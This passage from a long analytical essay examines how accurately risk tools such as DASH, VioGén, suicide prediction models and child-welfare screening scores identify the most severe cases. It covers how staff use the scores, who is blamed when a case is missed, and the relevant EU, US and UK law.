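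DASH has two proposed replacements. One is DARA, a new questionnaire from the College of Policing. The National Police Chiefs' Council decided in 2022 that forces should adopt it, but 20 of the 39 forces that answered the BBC's requests in 2025 were still using DASH. The other is a tool that Tori Olphin, a data scientist and former police officer, developed with Thames Valley Police, which draws on many more of the force's records. Olphin told the BBC that it's possible to do "much, much better", but the BBC gives no accuracy figures for the tool. Police records would help with victims who are afraid to answer questions, but they contain little about a man nobody has reported before.

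In August 2025 Jess Phillips, the safeguarding minister, told the BBC that DASH "doesn't work" but that services had to make the best of it until she could replace it. The government had commissioned SafeLives, the charity that developed DASH, to review how agencies handle risk. The New Statesman (2025) criticised that choice and reported that, according to the Home Office, DASH itself was not under formal review. Refuge (2025), a charity that routinely uses DASH, supported a government-led review but called the checklist an important part of assessing risk.

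### Predicting suicide

There is much more research on suicide. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies with 35 million records. Its 12 estimates for suicide from cohort studies, which follow a whole group of patients, gave a combined AUC of 0.69 and a sensitivity of 45% (interval 35% to 55%). This means the models classed the other 55% of people who died by suicide as low risk. They correctly classed 95% of the people who didn't die by suicide as low risk.

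Precision was 6% in these studies, where about 0.7% of people died by suicide within a year. For a model slightly better than the average one in the review, Spittal and colleagues calculate the precision at other base rates:

| Who gets a score | Suicides within a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| General population | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Patients leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Patients leaving hospital after self-harm | 2% | 17% |

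Even these figures are optimistic for a clinician assessing risk over the next few days or weeks, because fewer deaths happen in a shorter period.

The design of some studies makes risk tools look much more accurate. Case-control studies compare people who had the outcome with a chosen group who didn't, often in equal numbers. In these studies, sensitivity for self-harm was 82%, compared with 46% in cohort studies. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

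Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are no better than older questionnaires and too inaccurate to use for suicide screening or for deciding who gets treatment. Guidelines in several countries already advise against using risk categories to allocate care after self-harm. England's guideline body, NICE, instead recommends that a mental health professional talk with every patient who has self-harmed about why it happened and what they need. Spittal and colleagues see no reason to change these guidelines. They recommend that everyone whom a hospital treats for self-harm receive an assessment of needs, treatment for risk factors that can change, such as substance use, and aftercare that trials have shown to work.

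This advice is persuasive where a hospital can offer something useful to everyone, but the statistical case against ranking patients is weaker. Where a study reported several cutoffs, the reviewers used the one that flags the top 5%, which makes high sensitivity hard for any model to reach. Finding 45% of suicides among roughly 5% of patients is about nine times better than chance. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which follow-up contact was cost-effective at a sensitivity of only 17%, and cognitive behavioural therapy at 36%, both at 95% specificity. They reply that many people below the cutoff would also have benefited. That is a good reason not to withhold ordinary care from those people, but it doesn't help a service decide who should get a treatment it can't give to everyone.

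*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* makes the case for ranking people by risk within one high-risk group, people in New South Wales prescribed treatment for opioid dependence. Its model flagged about 5,160 of 28,000 people a month for further screening and identified 69% of cases of self-harm or suicide in the next 30 days. Screening only the flagged people would probably cost less than screening all 28,000, but it would miss nearly a third of the cases.

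### Why the ratings were too low

The tools may miss the worst cases because there are too few deaths to learn from. If so, pooling data across countries or predicting a wider category of harm should help. In Spain, partners killed about 15 women a year after a VioGén assessment. *Violencia machista* (Elia, 2026) reports a national total, with or without an assessment, of only 47 in 2026 by 25 November. The suicide research suggests that having more cases would be of limited help. In the cohort studies, self-harm was three times as common as suicide, but the models' sensitivity was almost the same, at 46% for self-harm and 45% for suicide. The AUC was higher for self-harm, at 0.80 against 0.69, so scarcity may still explain part of the problem.

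Another possible explanation is that the tools predict the wrong thing. The Spanish Ministry of the Interior's *Comprehensive follow-up system in cases of Gender Violence* describes a model that estimates the probability of further violence, and most further violence isn't lethal. A man who slaps his partner every month may be more likely to commit further violence than a man who has never hit his partner but is planning to kill her. In an article in the AI Incident Database, victims and lawyers say that VioGén gives too little weight to psychological abuse, which the ministry denies. If the victims and lawyers are right, the remedy is a separate measure of lethal risk, which the special relevance alarm tries to provide. Outsiders could judge the alarm if the ministry published how many cases had it and how many of the killed women's cases were among them.

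Poor answers are a third explanation, and the evidence for this one is more direct. A woman called Luz told the Times that she repeatedly got a low rating because she was too afraid and ashamed to tell the police everything. After she worked with a specialist lawyer, her rating rose to extreme. In Hemid's case, the police report notes that she was tired and wanted to go home, and her neighbours said nobody had interviewed them. Trained interviewers and more time might fix this, but a better formula wouldn't. Under the protocol, officers are now supposed to check several sources and have up to 72 hours to finalise the first form. A force could measure the effect by having specialists re-interview a random sample of women and comparing the ratings.

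In other cases the tool flagged the risk, but the protection failed. Of the 98 women, 43 had a rating of medium or above. Elia (2026) reports in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* that eight victims had restraining orders when they died. Hemid had one too, but her husband moved to within 500 metres of her home and kept threatening her.

### When protection works, a correct warning looks wrong

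Suppose VioGén rates a woman's risk as extreme, police guard her, and her former husband gives up his plan to kill her. The records show a high rating and no killing, just as they would for a false alarm, so successful protection lowers the tool's measured precision.

Protection also lowers measured sensitivity, because it prevents deaths among women with higher ratings. Suppose it halved the risk of death for women rated medium or above. Without it, 86 of them would have died instead of 43, along with the same 55 women with lower ratings. Sensitivity would then have been 61% (86 of 141 deaths) instead of 44%.

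This can't excuse the 55 deaths, because those women had low ratings and got little protection. Preventing other deaths changes their share of the total but not their number. Refitting the formula to these data could also make the signs that led police to guard a woman look harmless, as with child protection records.

The ministry says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% of cases to 15% since 2007. Protection could explain this, but so could more women reporting milder violence, or stricter courts. A better test would compare women just below the cutoff for medium risk with women just above it. Their danger is nearly the same but their protection differs, so a lower rate of repeat attacks just above the cutoff would be good evidence that protection works. Repeat attacks are common enough for this comparison, though killings are too rare. About 14% of women with a low rating reported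 further harm, and police had made more than 7 million assessments by early 2025.

### Are the tools better than a police officer's judgement?

The ministry's first defence is that nobody can predict such a rare event accurately. Its guide for officers, the Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), says an assessment estimates a probability and doesn't predict the future. So a killing after a low rating doesn't prove the rating was wrong, but 55 such killings in a sample of 98 are a good reason to look for errors.

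The second defence is that decisions were worse before VioGén. Antonio Pueyo, a psychologist who worked on the system, told the Times that decisions used to depend on the individual officer's experience, and that the system helps when a young officer is dealing with an attack late at night. A commander in Seville said his province gets about 20 new cases a day and can't protect everyone. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* criticises the system's low ratings but says nobody thinks things would be better without it.

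These are reasonable arguments, but none of them is based on a direct comparison with officers judging the same cases without a tool. The variation between British forces suggests that officers with a lot of discretion are inconsistent. A fixed formula gives two women with the same answers the same rating, although that rating can still be wrong.

Under the suicide guidance, every patient gets a proper assessment, which avoids the need for the comparison. Police could also improve the minimum protection every woman gets, but they can't guard 107,000 people, so someone has to choose whom to guard. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, suggests that people state their own decision before seeing the machine's. If Spanish officers recorded their own rating first, the ministry could count how many later attacks had been flagged by the officers and how many by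 the tool.

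## What do staff do with a score when a case may be severe?

A hotline worker who sees a risk score has also heard the allegation, which a model built on family history usually doesn't use. Agencies rely on that worker to catch severe cases the model misses, and some laws require human oversight for the same reason. Whether this works depends on how well staff judge reports without a score, and on what they do when they disagree with it.

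### Screening in Kentucky

Staff in Kentucky screen reports of child maltreatment with a structured intake tool, a checklist of criteria described in the Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky* (2026). They screen out about half of all reports. According to Ladd's *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* (2026), dozens of children die or nearly die every year after staff have screened out an earlier report about them.

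WKYT's *Kentucky lawmakers hear review on 2025 child fatalities* (2026) reports that a state panel examined 72 deaths and 176 near-deaths of children in Kentucky from 2025. In 63 of these 248 cases, or 25%, staff had screened out at least one earlier report, according to the local news site LINK nky. The panel found problems with the child protection department's work in 73% of the cases, including 50 where the department had not investigated thoroughly.

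*Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* (Ladd, 2026) describes an eight-year-old who weighed 22 pounds when first responders found her in November 2023. A year earlier, staff had screened out a report from someone worried that she had had infections and that nobody was bathing her properly.

As with the low ratings in Spain, the 25% alone doesn't show how good the screeners are. They dismiss about half of all reports, so even random choices would dismiss many reports about children who later come to harm. The count also includes any earlier report, however old and whatever it alleged. If staff dismissed half of all reports at random, a child with four reports would have a 94% chance of at least one dismissal.

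According to the Kentucky Legislative Oversight and Investigations Committee, the panel reviews only deaths and near-deaths that someone reported to the state as suspected abuse or neglect. Its counts therefore leave out cases that nobody recognised as abuse or neglect. The counts also don't show how many of the 63 children an investigation would have protected.

The counts show that many of the worst cases follow a dismissed report, and the files may explain why. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission says the state's process is often criticised for failing to link repeated reports. A score that summarises a family's history might help staff make those links.

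### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence on whether such a score helps comes from *Better Together*, by the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills. It describes a trial covering 4,681 children in one of Colorado's largest counties. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the tool's developers randomly assigned each household to have a score available or not, and later reports about the same household kept that assignment.

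Teams of about five social workers met on weekday mornings to decide which reports to investigate. After someone read the allegation aloud, a team member looked up the score. For households in the first group, the screen showed a number from 1 to 20 for each child and displayed the highest most prominently. It also showed the chance of a child entering foster care within two years, which was under 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The team then talked until everyone agreed on a decision. The teams didn't have to use the score, but they mentioned it in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

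The tool didn't change the overall rate of investigation, which was about 30%. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to see whether the children were safer, starting 30 days after each child's first report in the trial. They combined six kinds of hospital visit into a harm index. The table gives the main results. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the tool had no effect.

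| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm index (in standard deviations) | 0 | −0.05 | 0.046 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −60% | 0.004 |
| Injury admissions per child | 0.17 | −21% | 0.07 |
| High-priority admissions per child | 0.54 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Visits related to drugs or alcohol, per child | 0.08 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Avoidable emergency visits per child | 0.14 | −12% | 0.34 |
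| Visits for assault or self-harm, per child | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Visits with a maltreatment diagnosis, per child | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |

All six components fell, which is encouraging, but they overlap because one visit can count toward several of them. The overall result is only just statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the 21% drop in injuries narrowly misses significance.

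The result for the worst 1% of children matters most for severe cases. These children had index values from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above the mean, and the median child among them had a high-priority hospital visit every three months. Most of the children with an explicit maltreatment diagnosis were in this group. With the tool, the share of children in the group fell from 1.5% by about 0.9 percentage points. The 95% interval was roughly 0.3 to 1.5 points, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all of the original share. Grimon and Mills had not planned this comparison, which is a reason for some caution about its small p-value.

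The index also doesn't measure deaths. A child who died before reaching a hospital would not raise it. At the invented county's rate of one severe case in 500 reports, the trial's 2,832 reports would include only about six severe cases, far too few to show whether the tool prevented any.

### Why outcomes improved

The teams investigated roughly the same share of children at every score, with or without the tool. Colorado law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as clear allegations of sexual abuse, and rules one out when the allegation doesn't meet the legal definition of maltreatment, whatever the family's history. Many high-scoring children were already known to the agency. In the previous year, it had investigated 30% of those with the highest score, so another visit might have added little.

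With the tool, the teams chose different children to investigate among those with similar scores. Among the children they didn't investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the tool than without it, which suggests that the teams got better at recognising who was safe. Among those they did investigate, they found injuries on about 11% with the tool and 6% without it.

The difference was largest at the top of the scale. When teams worked without the tool, the children they dismissed who would have scored 20 went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.1 when teams had the tool.

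The score was based on old records, but it helped people judge new allegations. Grimon and Mills suggest that this was because teams no longer had to piece together the family's history and could pay more attention to what had changed. Teams with the tool were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and about 4 points more likely to use words such as "new" and "prior". Nearly all the benefit came from complicated reports. Harm fell by about 0.1 standard deviations in cases where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, and didn't fall in other cases.

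This explanation fits the results, but word counts are weak evidence of what people were thinking. Grimon and Mills also can't rule out that seeing any number, high or low, just reminded teams to consider the family's past.

### Would the score alone have done as well?

The law didn't allow a third group in which the score alone decided, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened. They took the children without a visible score and supposed that the agency had investigated the 30% with the highest predicted risk. They then worked out each child's outcome as follows:

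- If the score and the team agreed, they used the child's recorded outcome.
- If the team had investigated but the score would have dismissed the child, they assumed that skipping the investigation would have done no harm. This favours the algorithm.
- If the team had dismissed the child but the score would have led to an investigation, they assumed that investigating would have lowered harm by a fixed amount, the same for every child. They tried a range of amounts.

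Even with the assumption in its favour, the algorithm alone did slightly worse than staff with the score if an investigation lowers harm by less than one standard deviation. With larger effects, the two did about equally well. One standard deviation is about twice the difference between children who entered foster care and children who didn't. The differences between the two approaches weren't statistically significant, so the estimates don't prove that staff would do better, but they give no good reason to hand decisions to the algorithm. They also concern average harm and don't show which approach would find more of the worst cases.

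A milder option is to require an investigation above some score. Allegheny County has a similar rule that makes investigation the default for the highest scores. Such a rule would probably have added little in the Colorado trial, because the high-scoring children whose cases teams dismissed after seeing the score were close to average in later harm even without it.

Staff elsewhere have followed scores more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where the score went to supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. The supervisors placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, but changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Fewer reports are a less reliable sign of safety than fewer hospital visits,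 because reports depend on who happens to see the child. In the Colorado trial, the number of later reports didn't change detectably even though harm measured in hospitals fell.

Risk tools appear to have small effects across many agencies. In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) found that adopting them in 121 counties reduced the share of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment by about 1%. The reduction was mostly among children at relatively low risk, so it provides little evidence about severe cases.

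### What caseworkers said about the scores

For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed videos of 41 team meetings in Douglas County, another part of Colorado. The meetings covered 207 reports, and teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each. A random subset of the teams could see a score from 1 to 20, again based on the chance of removal from home within two years.

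When a score matched the team's own view, the team accepted it and moved on, and Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which a caseworker questioned such a score. Middling scores frustrated staff. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." Another called such scores "useless". The screen also showed the percentage of children removed at each score, which might have made a 12 easier to interpret, but the teams discussed only the score.

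When a score contradicted their view, caseworkers usually explained why the model was wrong. They had three main arguments:

- The model relied too much on history. One caseworker suspected that a physically injured child would have scored 1 if the family had had no record.
- It gave too much weight to particular risk factors, such as a parent's drinking, even when the child was in no danger from them.
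- It lacked context, such as whether the caller was trustworthy or a social worker was already helping the family.

Some of these arguments were sound. The model didn't use the current allegation, and a high score can reflect problems other than serious abuse. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says it stopped predicting new reports for that reason. But the caseworkers were often guessing about how the model worked. Some hadn't read the training materials, and many thought it used parents' criminal records, which it didn't.

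Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had dismissed an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had dismissed an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. After seeing a score of 20, they contacted the colleagues handling that case to make sure somebody talked to the family. In both cases the score led the team to reconsider the allegation, as one would want.

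Eiermann and colleagues also found no relationship between scores and decisions, and take this as confirmation that the scores rarely made anyone reconsider. The transcripts are better evidence for that conclusion than the statistics, because the Colorado trial also found no relationship, yet the score there seems to have helped teams choose more wisely among children with similar scores.

When teams saw the score may explain part of the difference. Teams in the trial saw it before their main discussion, whereas those in Douglas County were supposed to reach a view first. That order protects their independent judgement, but it may also make them more inclined to defend their view than to use new information. The Douglas County recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, so experienced users might behave differently.

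### A severe case with a middling score

Is it dangerous to ignore middling scores? Suppose the invented county gives each report a score from 1 to 20, with 500 reports at each score. Half of its severe cases involve a baby with unexplained bruises, and so do 0.5% of its other reports, whatever their score. The severe cases might be spread out like this:

| Score | Reports | Severe cases | Chance of a severe case | Chance if the report is about a bruised baby |
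|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3,500 | 1 | 0.03% | 3% |
| 8–13 | 3,000 | 4 | 0.13% | 12% |
| 14–19 | 3,000 | 7 | 0.23% | 19% |
| 20 | 500 | 8 | 1.6% | 62% |

Without a score, a report about a bruised baby has a 17% chance of being a severe case. A middling score of 10 lowers that chance only to 12%, so a worker who ignores the score loses very little information. The worker would be wrong to read the 10 as a finding of moderate danger and let it offset the bruises.

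Staff shouldn't dismiss a case just because its score is low. A bruised baby with a score between 1 and 7 has a 3% chance of being a severe case, nearly twice the 1.6% at which the county already gives families priority. If the county gave its first 60 places to the bruised babies and the other 440 to the families with the highest scores, it would find 13 or 14 of its 20 severe cases instead of 8.

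This is the best argument for human review, but it applies only when the allegation contains a strong warning. The other half of the county's severe cases have no such warning. The report about the Louisville girl mentioned infections and poor bathing, which thousands of less serious reports might also mention. If the family's records also contain little information, a worker and a model can both miss the case, and having one check the other won't help much.

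### Can staff tell when a score is wrong?

For a time, a technical fault made Allegheny County's tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could still look through the family's records and hear the allegation, so they had ways to notice an error.

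This is good evidence that the screeners weren't simply following the score. But most of the errors were mild, and a score counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model should have calculated. A miscalculation is easier to notice than a dangerous case with a score that is correct by that standard, such as a family with no history that gets a low score but is about to kill a child.

In interviews, Allegheny's screeners said the tool didn't take the allegation into account, so they had to weigh it themselves. Staff in the Colorado trial also knew this, because their training used the example of a clear sexual abuse allegation about a child with no history. Staff who understand why a score is low are less likely to find it reassuring. In Douglas County, one team explained a score of 1 by saying there was probably no history.

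How well this works also depends on who handles the report. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to send a report for investigation, even at the same risk score. The senior workers may have been better at recognising danger or just more cautious.

A low score is most likely to do harm when staff are already inclined to dismiss a report, because it seems to give them a second reason to stop. The Douglas County teams never questioned a score that matched their own judgment. One caseworker there said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good." But the match means very little if the caller left out the worst facts and the family has no record, because neither the team nor the model had the information that mattered.

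Some evidence suggests that false reassurance isn't common. Eiermann and colleagues report no case in which a team dropped an investigation because of a low score, and in the Colorado trial the children whose reports teams dismissed did better with the tool than without it. But at a rate of one severe case in 500, the 207 reports from Douglas County probably included none, and the Colorado result is an average. An agency could check for false reassurance directly by having experienced staff reread a random sample of dismissed low-scoring reports without seeing the scores, and counting how many they would have investigated.

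## Who answers for a severe case that the model missed?

Suppose a neighbour calls the invented county's hotline about a four-month-old boy who cries most of the night. The family has no record with the county. The model scores the report 9 out of 20, the screener dismisses it, and five weeks later the mother's new boyfriend kills the child. The decision is recorded under the screener's name, but several other people had already made choices that put the family in the middle of the list.

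### The choices behind one missed case

Agencies differ in how they divide the work, but it usually looks something like this:

| Choice | Who usually makes it | Record it usually leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome to predict | Agency managers and developers | A methods report, often with reasons |
| Which cases to exclude | A data analyst | A line of code, sometimes a sentence in the methods report |
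| Loss function and accuracy measure | A data scientist, or the software's default setting | Code and a table of results |
| How many families get priority | Agency managers, within their budget | A policy or staffing plan |
| What the score is said to mean | The vendor, and whoever signs the contract | A bid, a contract and training slides |
| Whether to investigate this report | The screener, sometimes with a supervisor | A name, a date, the score and a written reason |

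Suppose the county trained its model to predict removal from home, as Allegheny did. Agencies mostly remove children from families they already know, so a first report about a baby would tend to get a modest score. The Danish developers also chose removal. In *Ethical considerations in research when building predictive risk modelling*, Villumsen, Rosholm and colleagues (2024) explain that Danish registers contain no direct measure of maltreatment, and that they first tried milder services and later severe reports as outcomes. They call their choice "definitely debatable" and acknowledge that a poor stand-in for maltreatment could lead a model to overlook families who need help.

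The analyst then decides which cases to leave out. The county might drop children who died, as the developers of Hello Baby did, because those children could not later be removed from home. It might also lose the reports that screeners dismissed. Leslie, Holmes and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics Review of Machine Learning in Children's Social Care*, point out that a model trained on investigation findings has no outcomes for reports that nobody investigated. A similar boy from an earlier year could therefore be missing from the training data for either reason. Leslie and colleagues recommend that developers record and explain every data-cleaning decision.

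The choice of accuracy measure gets less attention. Villumsen and colleagues compared four kinds of model by AUC and chose XGBoost, at 85.9%, over ordinary logistic regression, at 83.9%, although its predictions are harder to explain. AUC is a reasonable measure of how well a model ranks all the referrals, but it doesn't show how many severe cases are among the families an agency can reach. A developer who chooses a model by AUC has therefore decided, perhaps without noticing, to give severe cases no special importance.

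Outsiders often can't check any of this. Munro notes that many companies refuse to publish their algorithms, which they regard as intellectual property. Academic developers publish more, but not consistently. Hall (2023), a systematic review, found 15 studies that built machine learning models for child welfare and suggested how agencies could use them. Fewer than half considered ethics, equity or bias, or involved the people affected, and two reported too little for the reviewers to rate their models' performance.

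The county could find out how much each choice mattered by changing it and refitting the model. Suppose the boy's family originally ranked 5,800th out of 10,000. Putting the deaths back in the data moves the family to 4,900th, and predicting serious injury instead of removal moves it to 1,900th. Neither change alone puts the family in the county's 500 places, but making both moves it to 430th. The analyst and the managers who chose the outcome could then each say, correctly, that changing their own decision alone wouldn't have given the boy's family priority.

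The screener could also have made a difference by asking the neighbour about the people living in the home. The neighbour might have mentioned the new boyfriend, who was not in the model's data.

### Why the blame tends to reach the screener

Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* how people blame a human operator for the failure of an automated system that the operator only partly controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

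One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generators, and the indirect reading operators relied on was wrong. Managers had also known for weeks about problems with a pipe that helped set off the accident. The operators did make mistakes, but other people's decisions had left them with bad information.

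Elish doesn't think operators get the blame every time an automated system fails. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. The technicians had no way to see the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of investigation. Elish expects operators to get the blame when an accident gets immediate publicity and the operator could see that something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to fix it.

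Some of this fits child protection well. A child's death gets immediate publicity, and Munro writes that society harshly criticizes an agency that leaves a child with parents who then kill the child. The screener's decision is also much easier to find than the analyst's, because it has a name and a date on it.

The way developers describe their tools adds to this. Elish points out that an autopilot meets its certification standard as long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. A risk model sold as decision support can have the same effect. Villumsen and colleagues say their model doesn't recommend decisions and that the social worker will always have more information about the family than the model does. This is sensible advice to a social worker, but taken literally it would make every missed case the worker's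 fault.

The comparison is weaker in other ways. A screener has more control than the operators at Three Mile Island had, because the screener has heard the allegation, can search the records and can usually override the score. Allegheny's screeners often overrode scores that a technical fault had made wrong. The public also blamed social workers for children's deaths long before social workers had scores to use, so the technology can't be the main cause of the blame.

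Managers can also blame the software, which mainly protects them when their own department contributed to the failure. In Illinois, the head of the department blamed the tool, although the department had supplied faulty data and paid for little extra help.

The risk of blame probably also affects how staff use a score. A screener who dismisses a report with a score of 19 leaves written evidence that they ignored a warning. If the score was 3 and the child later dies, the screener can cite the score to defend the decision. This gives screeners a reason to follow low scores.

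More blame for missed cases wouldn't necessarily protect more children. Leslie and colleagues describe a "culture of blame, shame and fear" in English social work. They cite figures showing that formal child protection investigations rose from 15% of referrals in 2009–10 to 26% in 2015–16, while the proportion that confirmed the concern fell by 20%. Fear of blame may not be the only cause, but the figures are consistent with frightened staff investigating weaker cases.

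### The EU's AI Act

Elish writes about perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The most detailed legal duties are in the EU's AI Act, but those for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those in law enforcement.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

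Once these rules apply, the main duties will be:

- **Data.** Developers must check their data for gaps and biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A technical file must describe how the developer selected and cleaned the data, and the Act gives outlier detection as an example of cleaning.
- **Accuracy.** The system must be appropriately accurate for its purpose, and its instructions must state how accurate it is and by what measure.
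- **Human oversight.** The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override it.
- **Incidents.** Developers must report serious incidents to regulators, including deaths to which the system directly or indirectly led.

Of the rules in this section, the technical file requirement comes closest to making developers disclose the severe cases they excluded. But developers have to show the file only to regulators. A developer could probably comply by describing how it excluded data, such as by dropping every value more than three standard deviations from the mean, without counting how many deaths this removed. Developers also choose their own accuracy measure, so reporting a good AUC might be enough to comply even if the system misses most deaths. It's also unclear whether a low score "indirectly leads" to a death when a parent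 kills the child and a screener made the final decision.

The Act may not cover every tool, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call domestic violence risk assessment a "classic example" of a high-risk use by police. They warn that police could withhold protection from a victim if the system misses a case and officers rely on it too much. Developers can't avoid the rules by having an officer make the final decision, because human involvement doesn't change a system's purpose.

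That category covers only tools used by or on behalf of law enforcement agencies. A child protection agency's model would more likely fall under the category for essential public services. The draft's examples for that category include a system that decides who gets scarce hours of home care, so a model like Hello Baby's, which ranks families for support, would probably count. A hotline model fits less easily, because an investigation isn't a service that families apply for.

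Even VioGén might fall outside the Act, because its formula doesn't use machine learning and the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The guidelines are still a draft and won't be binding, although the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says national regulators are expected to follow them.

### American and British rules

States and counties run child protection in the United States, so federal rules on AI hardly affect it. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to appeal. The memorandum doesn't bind county hotlines, but the federal government could attach similar conditions when it pays for state pilots.

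A 2023 Connecticut law requires state agencies to publish a list of the AI systems they use and, before deploying a system, to assess whether it would discriminate unlawfully. The law applies to the state's child protection department, but it doesn't require a count of the deaths that a developer excluded or a model missed.

Federal child abuse law requires states that receive certain grants to allow public disclosure of information about cases in which a child died or nearly died from abuse or neglect. That information might include the child's score, but it wouldn't show how many other children with the same score were safe, which a reader would need to know to judge the model.

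In Britain, central government departments must publish records of their significant algorithmic tools under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The form covers data cleaning and model performance, so a department could use it to report excluded deaths and missed severe cases, but it has no specific question about either. The requirement doesn't apply to police forces or to local councils, which run children's services. Data protection law restricts significant decisions that a computer makes on its own, but it does little to regulate a score that a social worker genuinely considers before deciding.

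None of these rules requires an agency to publish how many severe cases its developers excluded or what share of deaths and critical injuries its model flags.

### Suing an American agency

A family whose child died after a screener dismissed a report would usually find it hard to sue the agency. In the leading case, *DeShaney v. Winnebago County*, social workers in Wisconsin received repeated reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was abusing him, but they left him at home. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution's guarantee of due process doesn't generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence.

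The state does owe a duty to children in its custody, and many federal appeals courts allow claims when officials created a danger or made it worse. Dismissing a report would rarely qualify, because it leaves the child in the same danger as before. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Supreme Court also rejected a due process claim by a mother whose husband killed their three daughters after police failed to enforce a restraining order.

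Families can sometimes sue for negligence under state law, but many states give agencies immunity for decisions that involve judgement or policy. Choosing a model or setting the number of priority places could well count as policy. A claim against the vendor would avoid some of these immunities, but the family would still have to show that a better score would have changed the screener's decision and that an investigation would have saved the child.

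When an agency wrongly removes a child, the parents are in a somewhat better position. The Constitution protects their right to care for their children, so they can at least bring a due process claim, though individual workers often have immunity. An agency therefore has more to fear in federal court from a wrongful removal than from a missed case, but publicity after a death gives it more reason to fear missing one. The person who cleaned the data has little reason to worry about either lawsuits or publicity.

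### Average gains and the worst harms

If the law leaves so much open, agencies must decide for themselves whether to use a model they know will miss severe cases. What Works for Children's Social Care, the centre that ran the English trial, commissioned the review by Leslie and colleagues to ask whether such models are ethical at all. The researchers, from the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford's Rees Centre, drew on existing research, a discussion with 31 stakeholders and a workshop with 10 family members who had experience of children's social care. They answered with conditions that a model would have to meet, rather than a yes or no.

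People who favour using a model argue that staff without one miss severe cases too. Suppose the invented county's staff would find 5 of its 20 severe cases without a model and 8 with one. If finding a case is enough to prevent the harm, rejecting the model because it misses 12 children would leave 15 harmed. This is a good argument, because a model should be compared with what tired screeners using a slow database would find without it, rather than with perfection.

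But the 8 may not include all of the original 5. Suppose that without the model, staff would have found two children whom they now miss because a low score of 4 reassures them. The county saves five other children and loses these two. A defender of the model can reply that any change in how an agency works will shift risk between children, and that nobody knows beforehand which children will be affected. That seems right to me as long as the county is comparing deaths with deaths.

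The argument is much weaker when the gains are of a different kind. Suppose a new model reduces minor harm by 1,000 points across the county's 10,000 families but misses two more severe cases, each of which adds 40 points. Total harm still falls by 920 points, but the model counts as an improvement only because the scale treats a child's death as just 40 points worse than an average outcome. Critics who say that average gains can't make up for the worst harms would reject that scale, and so would most parents.

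Some official methods are consistent with the critics' view on this point. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, describes a European Commission method for EU-funded AI researchers. Researchers rate the likelihood and severity of harm to each right separately, on four levels, and don't average across rights, so they couldn't offset a severe risk to a child's life with small benefits elsewhere. But the method doesn't show how to choose between two severe risks, such as missing a killing and wrongly taking a child from its parents.

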